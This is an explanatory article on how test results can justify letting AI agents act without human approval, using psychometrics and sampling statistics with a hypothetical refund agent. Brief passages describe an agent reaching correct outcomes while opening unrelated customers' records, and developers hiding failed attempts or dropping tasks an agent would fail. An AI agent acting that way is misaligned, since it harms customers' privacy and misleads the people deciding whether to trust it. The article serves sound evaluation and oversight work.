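# Setting pass thresholds for AI agents: when a test result justifies permission to act

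## From a test result to permission to act

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that can produce text and also take actions such as issuing payments, editing records, sending messages or running code. An organization can have a person approve each action before it takes effect, or it can let the agent act alone. Approving every action is slow and uses up much of the labor the agent was supposed to save, so organizations look for grounds to stop requiring it. They usually rely on a test in which the agent works through a set of tasks, someone counts the errors, and someone decides whether the count is low enough. Companies make this decision privately, and governments have begun to make it too, as Utah did when it agreed to let an AI system renew prescriptions.

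The same problem has long existed in human occupations. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, describe a license as a government agency's permission to work in an occupation, given to candidates who meet set requirements, usually including an examination. Licensing is meant to protect the public by ensuring at least minimum competence. They cite estimates of more than 1,100 licensed professions in the United States, covering roughly 30% of workers. Much of the theory about what a test result can justify comes from psychometrics, the study of measurement by tests, and much of the rest comes from factory inspection.

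### The basic terms

*Deployment authority* is permission for an agent to take real actions of a stated kind without a human approving each one. It is different from capability. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can choose how much an agent does without its user, whatever the agent is able to do. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy, while a weaker one may run alone on simple, well-bounded work. They define five levels of autonomy, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Granting deployment authority moves the user from approver toward observer.

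The *task domain* is the set of tasks, with their conditions, that a permission is meant to cover. The *evaluation sample* is the set of tasks on which testers tried the agent. The *pass threshold* is the rule for granting or refusing authority based on the test results. In the simplest case, the rule is a single *cut score*. *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* (Zieky and Perie) defines a cut score as a selected point on a test's score scale that determines whether a score is sufficient for some purpose. A pass threshold can also combine conditions, such as a limit on total errors and a ban on any error of an especially serious kind.

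AI developers also set danger thresholds, which mark the point at which a model has become capable enough, for example at finding flaws in other people's software, to need stronger safeguards. Feng and colleagues mention the Responsible Scaling Policy of the AI company Anthropic, which classes systems showing "low-level autonomous capabilities" as posing "significantly higher risk." A high score brings more restrictions under a danger threshold, whereas it earns an agent more freedom under a pass threshold. The serious mistake with a pass threshold is to overestimate the agent, while with a danger threshold it is to underestimate the model. A test that fails to draw out a system's best performance therefore makes the serious mistake less likely when used with a pass threshold, but more likely when used with a danger threshold.

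Suppose a retailer receives 20,000 refund requests a month and wants an agent to settle them. The agent reads the customer's message and the order record, applies the retailer's policy, and pays or refuses. In a test of 300 tasks, the agent decides 6 wrongly, so it is 98% correct. If the same error rate held in use, the agent would make 400 wrong decisions a month.

### Four inferences between the score and the permission

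That "if" covers several separate assumptions. The psychometrician Michael Kane developed the most widely used account of them. Kane treats validity as a property of a particular interpretation and use of a test's scores, not of the test itself. Supporting that interpretation and use takes an argument with four inferences. *Scoring* goes from what the candidate did to a mark for it, and assumes correct grading. *Generalization* goes from the marks on these tasks to the expected mark on all such tasks, which psychometricians call the universe score. *Extrapolation* goes from performance on test tasks to performance in real work. *Decision* goes from expected performance to an action such as granting a license.

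*Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for medical educators, stresses that any of these steps might be unjustified. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) adapts the scheme to machine learning and keeps Kane's comparison of the argument to a bridge, in which one failed span can bring down the conclusion even if the others are intact. *AgentStripes* (2026), which rates the maturity of AI agents from the files in their software releases, uses the same four inferences to set out what its ratings would have to withstand. The argument from the refund agent's 98% can fail at any of the four.

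Scoring can miss errors if, for example, an automatic checker compares the agent's verdict, pay or refuse, with an answer key but ignores the amount. Suppose that in 15 of the 294 tasks marked correct, the agent rightly decided to pay but paid the wrong sum. The true count would then be 21 errors in 300, or 7%, which would mean 1,400 wrong decisions a month. Even if the sample were perfectly representative and the test conditions perfectly realistic, the retailer's estimate of the error rate would be too low by a factor of three and a half.

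This is a common fault in agent testing. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) cites a review by Zhu and colleagues of ten widely used agent benchmarks, the standard task sets on which developers compare agents. Seven had serious flaws. Either a trivial agent could pass without the skill being tested, or the grader gave credit for wrong completions. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examined five widely used benchmark configurations and found that none had an assessment of the grading step's validity that the paper's model could quantify. A fixed, rule-based grader can also be invalid, because it can consistently apply the wrong rule, as the refund checker above does.

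A test result can fail to generalize even when the grading is flawless. The retailer's testers might have taken all 300 tasks from the clothing department, where the records were tidiest. If clothing accounts for 60% of requests and electronics for 40%, and the agent errs on 2% of clothing requests and 10% of electronics requests, its overall error rate is 5.2%, or 1,040 wrong decisions a month. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together are enough to justify generalizing from a test result: the evaluation data are independent of the model, they are independent random draws from one population, and there are enough of them. The clothing sample breaks the second condition, and tuning the agent on the same 300 tasks would break the first.

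Even small differences in how test items are collected can change scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, a large image collection used to compare image-classification programs, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Programs did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, which Recht and colleagues attributed to subtle differences in how the images were collected, but the ranking of the programs stayed the same. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* reports a similar pattern for agents and recommends relying on rankings, partly because benchmark tasks are a convenience sample and absolute scores are misleading from the start. That advice is sensible for choosing between agents but little help in setting a pass threshold, which requires the absolute figure, because the refund agent could beat every rival and still make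 2,000 mistakes a month.

To see how extrapolation can fail, suppose the testers drew the tasks at random from a full year of archived requests in every department and graded them correctly, and the agent's error rate over all such requests really is 2%. Live customers can reply to the agent's decisions. Some whom it rightly refused send a second message with a new story, and the agent, which was not tested on second messages, pays them. If 600 customers a month get money this way, wrong decisions rise from 400 to 1,000 a month. Testing more archived requests would not have revealed the problem, because those customers could not reply to the agent.

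A count of right answers also leaves out some harms. The refund agent might settle a request correctly after opening the order histories of a dozen unrelated customers. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that people who deploy agents naturally take a good benchmark score to mean an agent is ready for use, while grading by outcome alone lets harmful or costly steps go undetected. According to Margolis and colleagues, professional testing has well-understood procedures for scoring and generalization, but extrapolation and use are much harder to support. Extrapolation and use are also hard to support in agent testing, and judging by the evidence about graders and convenience samples, its scoring and generalization are not yet well supported either.

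Even if all three inferences hold, so that the agent will make 400 wrong decisions a month in real use, it doesn't follow that the retailer should let it act. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following Kane, give three conditions for a decision rule: it should reflect the value of the action for the goal, be fair across the relevant groups, and have no undesirable effects on the wider system compared with other rules. The refund agent could fail any of them. Its 400 mistakes might cost more than the staff time it saves. They might fall mostly on customers writing in a second language. People might learn that software now decides refunds and make many more false claims. In each case, the retailer could accept that the 98% figure is accurate and still refuse permission.

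*Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* examined a checklist for judging how well staff prepare a surgical robot. It found support for scoring and generalization, and partial support for extrapolation because the test took place on a working robot. The evidence was good enough to justify using the checklist for training but not yet for accreditation, which is the use closest to granting authority.

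Checking inferences one at a time can also miss problems with how they combine. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that an argument can fail even when each inference in it is justified, and gives a case from legal research in which a benchmark result and a deployment study could each be sound without combining to support a conclusion. The retailer might have its 300-task test of the agent working alone, plus a pilot at one store with very few complaints. If clerks at that store checked every decision before money moved, both results could be true without showing how the agent performs alone on live requests.

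### False passes and false failures

Even a careful argument can lead to the wrong decision in two ways. A *false pass* authorizes an unfit agent, and a *false failure* refuses a fit one. Margolis and colleagues point out that a testing program cannot identify which candidates it has misclassified, only that some of those near the cut score probably are. For agents, the two mistakes also differ in the evidence they leave. An unfit refund agent, once authorized, makes wrong payments that an audit can find. A fit agent that the retailer refused settles no requests, so it produces no evidence that the refusal was a mistake.

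Factory inspectors work with the same pair of risks when they decide whether to accept a batch of parts after examining a few. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes the rule they use, which has two numbers: the size of the sample, *n*, and the largest number of defective items, *c*, that still allows acceptance. If the true error rate is *p* and the sample is a fair random draw, the chance of passing is

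$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{c} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

This adds up the probabilities of making no errors, one error, and so on up to *c* errors. Plotting the sum against *p* gives the rule's operating characteristic (OC) curve. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* explains how to choose an acceptable defect rate, a rejectable defect rate, and the risk of error to tolerate at each.

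Suppose the retailer would be glad to have an agent with a 1% error rate and would regard one with a 4% error rate as unfit. With 300 test tasks, the formula gives these chances of a wrong decision under three possible rules:

| Errors allowed in 300 tasks | Chance of refusing the 1% agent | Chance of authorizing the 4% agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 3% | 4% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 24% |

The refund agent, with 6 errors, passes under the second and third rules and fails under the first. Tightening the rule from 9 errors to 3 nearly eliminates false passes but also rejects more than a third of good agents. Changing *c* lowers one risk only by raising the other, because the two kinds of agent can make the same number of errors. Lengthening the test to 600 tasks and allowing 12 errors lowers both risks to below 1%. These figures account only for chance, and a faulty answer key or an unrealistic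 test would add mistakes that the formula leaves out.

Where to set the threshold depends on which mistake is worse, and statistics cannot settle that. Zieky and Perie leave the judgment to policymakers, who should ask whether it is better to pass someone who deserves to fail or to fail someone who deserves to pass, and may then adjust the threshold a panel of experts has proposed. In health care, Margolis and colleagues observe, an unqualified practitioner can do deadly harm, while an overly strict standard limits the supply of qualified ones. The retailer faces the same trade-off with lower stakes. If its threshold is too low, it loses money and customers to bad decisions, and if it is too high, staff go on settling 20,000 requests a month by hand.

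Repeated attempts upset the balance the retailer has chosen. Margolis and colleagues note that allowing failed candidates to retest inflates the rate of false passes, and a developer can resubmit an agent far more often than a person can resit an examination. Under the 6-error rule, the 4% agent has about a 4% chance of passing on one attempt. Over ten attempts, each with 300 fresh tasks and no real improvement between them, its chance of passing at least once is about 35%. Licensing bodies have considered averaging a candidate's scores or counting only the latest one. They could also require a higher score on later attempts, though with human candidates that may raise legal concerns about equal protection. A retailer testing software has more freedom to tighten the rule at each resubmission, if it knows how many attempts there have been.

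## Defining a task domain and sampling from it

The chances of a wrong decision calculated above hold only if the 300 test tasks are a fair random sample of the requests the refund agent would settle. Before sampling, the retailer has to specify which requests those are. It might include requests by e-mail but not by telephone, for purchases up to $2,000, in English and Spanish. It also has to specify the working conditions, such as which records the agent can open and which version of the refund policy applies. Two testers who defined the domain differently could correctly report different error rates for the same agent.

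### The test as a sample of tasks

Psychometricians worked out the theory of sampling test items in the 1950s and 1960s. Foster and Palmer, in *Randomly Parallel Tests*, a bibliography from the testing company Caveon, trace it to a 1953 technical report by Frederic Lord. Lord imagined giving the same people many versions of a test, each a random sample of items from one large pool. Two versions might differ in difficulty, but random selection makes them equivalent on average and lets a tester calculate how much they are likely to differ. In 1957 Robert Tryon treated the items of a test as a sample from a "behavior domain" and considered the test reliable to the extent that scores on the sample matched scores on the domain. H. G. Osburn's "universe-defined" tests of 1968 required the tester to describe the universe of items explicitly and then draw from it at random.

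The universe score is the average over that whole universe, which for an agent means every task and condition in the domain. The refund agent's 98% is an estimate of this score, which nobody will ever observe directly.

Testers can seldom list every task, but they can sometimes write rules that produce them. Hively and colleagues did this in 1968 for arithmetic tests in the Job Corps, a US training program for young people. They wrote *item forms*, each generating a family of similar problems. A form for subtraction might fix the number of digits and whether the student must borrow, while the digits are chosen at random. Each trainee's test contained one problem from each form. Generating new problems also dealt with trainees who had been skipping the lessons, taking the fixed test, asking what they got wrong and retaking it at once. According to Foster and Palmer, the new tests were highly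 reliable, but Hively and colleagues had doubts about how well the scores generalized to the domains.

The retailer could write item forms too. One might describe a product returned some number of days after delivery, with or without a receipt, by a customer who says it arrived broken. The retailer could then use a set of these forms to generate 300 new tasks each time a developer resubmitted an agent.

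### More tasks or more runs

An agent built on a language model can settle the same request correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. A tester with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between adding tasks and repeating them. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out from 1963 onward, gives a way to compare the two. It extends the sampling idea from items to any condition that might change a score, such as the occasion or the grader, and estimates how much variation each contributes. If an agent attempts $n_t$ randomly drawn tasks and runs each one $n_r$ times, the variance of its average score around its universe score is

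$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{n_t n_r}$$

The task variance, $\sigma_t^2$, measures how much the agent's chance of error differs from task to task. The run variance, $\sigma_r^2$, measures how much its results differ between runs of the same task. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, while adding runs shrinks only the run term.

Suppose the refund agent's true error rate is 2%. When each result is either right or wrong, the two variances add up to 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0196. All of that variance comes from tasks if the agent always fails the same 2% of requests, and all of it comes from runs if every request has the same 2% chance of failing. Both designs below use 300 runs, and the figures are standard errors, the typical distance between the estimated error rate and the true one.

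| Share of variance that comes from tasks | 300 tasks, one run each | 30 tasks, ten runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| 25% | 0.8 points | 1.5 points |
| 50% | 0.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 100% | 0.8 points | 2.6 points |

The designs perform equally well only when the agent is equally likely to fail every request. In the bottom row, where the agent always fails the same requests, a random set of 30 has a 55% chance of containing none of them. The tester would then see 300 flawless runs from an agent that gets 400 requests a month wrong. With 300 different tasks, the chance of including none of those requests is 0.2%.

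Cost can change the choice. If preparing a task costs $c_t$ and a run costs $c_r$, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from running each task about

$$n_r = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_t^2}\cdot\frac{c_t}{c_r}}$$

times. Say the two variances are equal, staff need $25 worth of time to settle the right answer to a request, and a run costs 25 cents. Ten runs per task is then the best choice. The 30-task design costs $825, and spending the same money on single runs would buy only 32 tasks and a larger standard error. If past staff decisions already supply trustworthy answers, new tasks cost almost nothing and the retailer should run each one once.

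Real agents vary a lot from run to run. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), differences between runs of the same agent on the same task made up about 61% of the variance in scores pooled over three tasks, after subtracting each task's average. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one setup five times on 32 test points. Fifteen passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 varied, yet the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. That figure shows only how much the score would vary if the agent repeated the same 32 points. Different points could give a quite different total.

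Repeated runs are most useful for comparing agents on a fixed set of tasks. In an experiment described in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of six coding-agent setups ten times on the same 500 tasks. They calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36. Both agents in such a comparison face the same tasks, so an unusually easy set helps them equally, but it is a source of error when deciding whether a single agent passes.

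### Ranking agents and judging one agent

The fullest application of generalizability theory to agents so far is *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, October 2026). It analyzes 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, maintained by Princeton researchers, and a smaller set from a second collection, the Harbor Index. The main data cover 54 models on nine benchmarks, with 13 *scaffolds*. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and turns its output into actions. Not every model ran with every scaffold, so Hardy and colleagues fitted a Bayesian statistical model that can estimate variance components from incomplete data.

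They measured reliability as the share of variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. For ranking models, whatever scaffold they use, the coefficient is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_t} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MS}^2}{n_s} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_t n_s}}$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{MT}^2$ reflects models doing better on particular tasks, $\sigma_{MS}^2$ reflects models doing better with particular scaffolds, $\sigma_e^2$ is everything left over, and $n_s$ is the number of scaffolds. Adding tasks does nothing to $\sigma_{MS}^2/n_s$. With only two or three scaffolds per benchmark, that term soon dominates. Even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the coefficient by at most about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks, and on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it would go from 0.148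 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would do much more, raising the projected reliability of a general ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

A retailer buys the model and scaffold together as a complete agent, so it doesn't need to separate the two. For ranking complete agents, the coefficients ranged from 0.935 to 0.994, but Hardy and colleagues warn that reliable rankings do not imply reliable scores. If a test set is easy, every agent scores higher and the order stays the same, but an agent with a 4% error rate may look like one with 2%. Pass decisions depend on absolute scores, so their error estimates must include variation in task difficulty that affects all agents.

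Their estimates for τ-bench Airline, in which agents handle airline customers' requests under a written policy, show the size of the difference. These are shares of variance on the ordinary pass-or-fail scale, from their Bayesian linear model:

| Source of variation | Share | Error in a ranking of complete agents? | Error in an absolute score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between agents | 27% | No | No |
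| Difficulty of a task for all agents | 14% | No | Yes |
| Tasks that suit particular models or scaffolds | 9% | Yes | Yes |
| Everything else, including differences between runs | 49% | Yes | Yes |

Counting task difficulty as error raises the error variance by about a quarter. The exact shares are uncertain because only three scaffolds ran on this benchmark, and estimates of the task-difficulty share range from 14% to 28% across the study's five estimation methods.

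The same estimates can inform the choice between more tasks and more runs. For a single agent, the two task-related rows make up about a third of the remaining variance. The true task share may be higher, because the leaderboard rarely repeated runs, so it could not separate run-to-run noise from the last row. If the task share is one third, the 30-task design would have about twice the standard error of the 300-task design. The split could differ for the refund agent, because airline agents fail far more often than 2% of the time.

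Hardy and colleagues conclude that the leaderboard data contain too little signal for reliable absolute scores. This doesn't make every pass decision on such benchmarks unsound. Their coefficient is low partly because leading models now perform alike, and a test that cannot tell two excellent agents apart may still show that both are far above the mark. Robert Brennan and Michael Kane had proposed an index for pass-or-fail tests in 1977 that allows for this:

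$$\Phi(\lambda) = \frac{\sigma_p^2 + (\mu - \lambda)^2}{\sigma_p^2 + (\mu - \lambda)^2 + \sigma_\Delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance between candidates, $\mu$ their average score, $\lambda$ the cut score, and $\sigma_\Delta^2$ the error variance of an absolute score. The index rises as the average moves away from the cut score, even if the candidates are identical. A retailer with one agent can skip the index and compare the standard error with the gap between 2% and the highest error rate it would accept.

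Benchmark builders often make absolute scores harder to interpret by choosing tasks for their difficulty. The Harbor Index keeps 82 tasks from a pool of more than 6,000, partly by filtering for hard ones. This is a sensible way to separate strong agents, but Jason Millman warned in 1974, as Foster and Palmer report, that choosing items by difficulty "destroys the random selection process". He would let testers use difficulty statistics to find faulty items and then repair or remove them.

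### Strata and weights

Random selection can still leave a tester with too few tasks of an important kind. Suppose 5% of refund requests are for more than $500, and the agent errs on 20% of these but on only 1% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 1.95%. A random sample of 300 would contain about 15 of these larger requests, and the estimated error rate for them would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

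*Stratified sampling* divides the domain into groups, or strata, and draws from each separately. Lord described a version of it in 1955, and Rajaratnam, Cronbach and Gleser worked it into generalizability theory ten years later. The retailer could test 200 ordinary requests and 100 expensive ones. It should then expect 2 errors in the ordinary group and 20 in the expensive group, or 22 in 300. The raw rate of 7.3% is misleading, because expensive requests make up a third of the test but a twentieth of the work. The retailer has to weight each stratum's error rate, $\hat{p}_h$, by its share of the domain, $W_h$:

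$$\hat{p} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat{p}_h = 0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 1.95\%$$

The standard error for expensive requests falls to 4 points, and the overall standard error falls slightly too, from 0.8 to 0.7 points.

Weights can also reflect harm. If a wrong decision costs $40 on an ordinary request and $600 on an expensive one, the agent's monthly errors cost $7,600 in the first group and $120,000 in the second. Weighted by the money at stake, its error rate is 9.4%. An agent that made more of its errors on ordinary requests could have a higher frequency-weighted error rate and still lose the retailer much less money. The retailer should choose the weights before it sees the results, since they change what the universe score means.

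Stratifying a sample improves precision only if agents' scores differ between strata, and they may not differ much between broad categories. *NetConfArena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents configure computer networks, divides its tasks into categories, subcategories, templates and individual instances. Its templates are much like Hively's item forms. Differences between instances accounted for a median of 57% of the variance in scores, and subcategories and templates together accounted for 38%, which left little for the broad categories. A tester who drew only one instance from each template could therefore misjudge how the agent does on the others. Scores did not vary within some templates, often because the agent had passed every instance or failed every one.

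### The reactor operator examination

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases a licensing examination on a written domain. The federal regulation, as FindLaw reproduces it, requires a "representative selection of questions" on what a reactor operator needs to know and do. NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* gives the selection procedure. It starts from a catalogue of knowledge and ability statements for the type of reactor, each with an importance rating. The examiners draw statements at random, normally excluding those rated below 2.5, and someone then writes or finds a question for each one.

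The operator's written examination has 75 questions. For a boiling-water reactor, 26 are on emergencies and abnormal events, 37 on plant systems, 6 on general knowledge such as radiation control, and 6 on reactor theory and thermodynamics. The standards describe a method in which the examiner uses numbered tokens to draw an event or system, then a category of knowledge or ability, then a statement within that category. Every system in a group must have one question before any gets another. In NRC's *Boiling-Water Reactor Examination Outline* (2023) for the Clinton plant, the 20 questions drawn for the main emergency group cover six categories, with three or four from each.

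An applicant needs 80% to pass, which is 60 correct answers if no question is deleted. Applicants also take an operating test that includes work in a simulator. Senior operators answer 25 more questions and need 80% overall and 70% on those 25.

Emergencies take up about a third of the written examination but very little of an operator's working life, so the NRC is weighting topics by consequence. An 80% score therefore doesn't estimate how often an operator would be right on an ordinary day.

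The rules on leaving topics out are just as relevant to agents. An examiner may reject a drawn statement if, for example, it doesn't apply to the plant or nobody can write a sound question on it. The author must record the reason, and the NRC's chief examiner draws the replacement at random. The examiner may not reject a statement because the plant's training never covered the topic. If developers could drop tasks because their agent hadn't trained on them, they would remove the tasks it was most likely to fail.

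Newer kinds of reactor may have no suitable catalogue. In its guidance for plants under the Part 53 rules, the NRC has applicants develop their own list of knowledge, skills and abilities from a systematic analysis of the job. A company with a new type of agent is in much the same position.

Random selection of topics doesn't guarantee good questions. NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024), which assesses the current edition of the standards, reports an audit that found flaws in nine of 96 questions on fundamentals from 14 examinations. The examinations remained valid for licensing. One flawed question, taken from an older question bank, asked what a temperature sensor would show if its circuit broke. The bank's answer assumed a simple circuit, but the plant's sensors used a more complex one and behaved differently. The topic had been chosen at random, but the question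 had been written for reactors in general.

### Loevinger's objection

Jane Loevinger raised this problem in 1965 as an objection to the whole theory. She argued that speaking of a population implies that someone could, in principle, list its members or state a rule that produces them. No such list or rule exists for test items, which people construct rather than draw at random from a real universe. Cronbach and colleagues had already acknowledged that universes are usually vague and that strict random sampling never happens in practice. If they are right, a standard error for a universe score assumes random sampling that did not take place.

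Defenders of the theory answer with a 1956 argument by Jerome Cornfield and John Tukey about experiments in general. A geneticist may experiment on one strain of fruit fly and draw conclusions about all fruit flies. Statistics supports those conclusions only for flies like the ones in the experiment, and the geneticist must rely on knowledge of biology to extend them to other flies. Similarly, a test score supports a statistical conclusion about tasks like those observed, and someone who knows the work must judge how closely such tasks resemble the real ones. Hardy and colleagues take this position. They treat benchmark tasks as draws from each benchmark's own process of construction and grading, and add that success on more tasks of that kind doesn't show that the benchmark represents all real uses.

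McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, defends domains on other grounds. He considers the idea essential to psychometrics because an infinite domain of items defines the attribute a test measures. This helps explain what a score means, but it doesn't ensure that a particular set of 300 tasks is a fair sample.

Loevinger was thinking of test items that someone has to write, but some tasks for agents already exist. A retailer with a year of archived requests can sample them at random, and Freiesleben and Zezulka note that a random sample from an existing population can be enough to support generalization. Loevinger's objection therefore fails for the archive, though next year's live requests may not resemble it.

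It can lose that advantage while preparing the test. Suppose that 10% of archived requests are ambiguous, and that the agent errs on 11% of those and 1% of the clear ones. Its overall error rate is then 2%. If the testers discard the ambiguous requests because nobody can agree on an answer, they will estimate the error rate at 1%, which is correct for clear requests, but the agent will also receive ambiguous ones. A record of rejected tasks like the NRC's would at least show how much of the domain the testers had removed.

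Where there is no archive, or where testers must invent rare and dangerous cases, Cornfield and Tukey's reply supports a much narrower conclusion, because the calculation covers only tasks that the same writers would produce by the same method. Those writers may favor tidy, easily graded cases. Item forms provide the generating rule Loevinger demanded, but someone still has to choose the forms.

In 1971, Cronbach suggested checking a domain's written definition by giving it to two teams and having each build a test without seeing the other's. If the refund agent made 2 errors on one team's 150 tasks and 12 on the other's, the definition would probably be leaving too much to the writers' judgment. Having either team write more tasks would not show the retailer which error rate to believe.

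## What a finite sample shows about an error rate

Suppose the retailer has defined its task domain and drawn the test tasks from it at random. A faulty agent can still get a perfect score, because the sample may happen to miss the tasks it would get wrong. An agent that errs on 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 300 of them without a mistake.

In general, an agent with error rate $p$ makes no errors on $n$ independent tasks with probability $(1-p)^n$. The *upper bound* after an error-free test is the error rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

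$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. After 300 error-free tasks, the exact bound is 0.99% and the approximation gives 1%. Turning the formula around gives the number of error-free tasks a tester needs:

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free tasks at 95% confidence | Error-free tasks at 99% confidence |
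|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Cutting the target error rate to a tenth requires ten times as many tasks. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more.

The 95% describes the testing procedure, not the agent. A retailer that authorizes agents only when their upper bound is below its limit will pass an agent whose error rate is at or above the limit no more than 5% of the time, but fewer than 95% of the agents it authorizes may be fit. Suppose developers submit 100 agents, of which 90 are exactly at the limit and 10 are good enough to pass half the time. On average, about 4.5 unfit agents and 5 fit ones will pass, so nearly half of the authorized agents will be unfit.

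### The observed rate and the upper bound

The same reasoning applies when the agent makes errors. The upper bound is the error rate at which the chance of making that many errors or fewer falls to 5%. If the agent makes 6 errors in 300 tasks, the observed rate is 2% and the upper bound is about 3.9%.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this exact calculation, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, to test control software whose inner workings the vendor keeps secret. It certifies a system only if the bound is no higher than the failure rate the buyer will tolerate. It rejects the simpler method of adding a multiple of the standard error to the observed rate, because that method is unreliable near zero. After an error-free test, it gives an upper bound of 0%, however short the test was. The Clopper–Pearson bound requires independent trials, so *CORE-RL* resets its simulator to a fresh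 random state before each one.

Whether the refund agent passes can depend on which figure the retailer compares with its limit. Suppose the limit is 3%. The agent passes if the rule uses the observed rate and fails if it uses the upper bound. With 300 tasks, the first rule allows 9 errors and the second only 3, which gives these chances of passing:

| True error rate | Rule: observed rate at most 3% | Rule: upper bound below 3% |
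|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% | 65% |
| 2% | 92% | 15% |
| 3% | 59% | 2% |
| 4% | 24% | 0.2% |

The observed-rate rule authorizes an agent whose true error rate is at the limit more than half the time. The upper-bound rule almost never does, but it also rejects 85% of agents whose true error rate is 2%. A longer test would let more of those agents pass. If the observed rate stayed at 2%, the upper bound would be about 2.9% after 1,000 tasks and 2.5% after 3,000. A policy that requires only an error rate below 3% therefore doesn't specify whether to compare the observed rate or the upper bound with the limit, or how long the test should be, and either choice can change the result.

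### Stopping a test early

A fixed test of 300 tasks wastes effort on an agent that gets five of the first twenty wrong. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that stops as soon as the evidence is clear. Suppose the retailer again regards 1% as a good error rate and 4% as an unfit one, and tolerates a 5% risk of a wrong decision in each case. After $n$ tasks with $k$ errors, the tester calculates how much more probable the results are for the 4% agent than for the 1% agent:

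$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{0.04}{0.01}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.96}{0.99}\right)^{n-k}$$

Each error multiplies the ratio by 4, and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.97. The tester refuses the agent if the ratio reaches 19, which is 0.95 divided by 0.05, and authorizes it if the ratio falls to 1/19. An agent with no errors passes after 96 tasks, and each error adds about 46 more. The tester refuses an agent that makes three errors in the first 42 tasks. By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 160 tasks on average for the 1% agent and about 100 for the 4% agent, while a fixed test with similar risks takes 300.

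Borderline agents can take longer to test. If the refund agent's 6 errors were spread evenly through the test, it would reach task 300 with no decision, then pass at task 372 if it made no more errors.

A tester can't get the same savings by repeatedly checking the ordinary upper bound. Suppose the retailer recalculates the bound after every task and authorizes the agent as soon as it drops below 4%. An agent whose true error rate is exactly 4% would pass more than 10% of the time within 300 tasks, because each recalculation gives it another chance to pass by luck. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) uses intervals that remain valid whenever the tester stops. To allow this, the intervals are somewhat wider than ordinary ones at any given sample size.

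### Related tasks and repeated attempts

All of these calculations count tasks as independent. Tasks generated from the same template usually aren't, because an agent that misreads one late return without a receipt will probably misread the next. If each template supplies $m$ tasks and results within a template have correlation $\rho$, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

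With 300 tasks from 30 templates, 10 from each, and a correlation of 0.3, the test gives as much information as 300/3.7, or about 81, independent tasks. If the agent made no errors, the upper bound would be 3.6% instead of 1%. At the refund agent's observed error rate of 2%, the bound would rise from 3.9% to roughly 7%. The retailer needs more templates rather than more tasks from the same ones, since even an unlimited number of tasks from 30 templates would be equivalent to only 100 independent tasks.

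Retakes also raise the risk of a false pass. If the risk is 5% per attempt, the chance of at least one false pass in 14 independent attempts is $1 - 0.95^{14}$, or about 51%. This can happen without formal resubmissions, since a developer might try 14 versions of an agent's instructions on fresh sets of tasks and send the retailer only the version that passed.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk by the number of attempts. To keep the total risk at 5% over 14 attempts, each attempt may carry a risk of only 0.36%. Showing an error rate below 1% then takes 561 error-free tasks instead of 299. If nobody knows how many attempts there will be, the retailer can allow a 2.5% risk for the first and halve it for each later attempt, so the total never exceeds 5%. The first attempt would need 368 error-free tasks and the fourth 574. Neither method works if the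 developer conceals failed attempts.

### Imperfect judges

Larger samples require more grading, and testers increasingly give that work to another language model, called the judge. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows for the judge's mistakes. People grade a small set of outputs, and the judge grades the same set. Comparing the two sets of grades gives the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of wrong outputs it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of correct outputs it flags. The judge then grades a much larger set alone.

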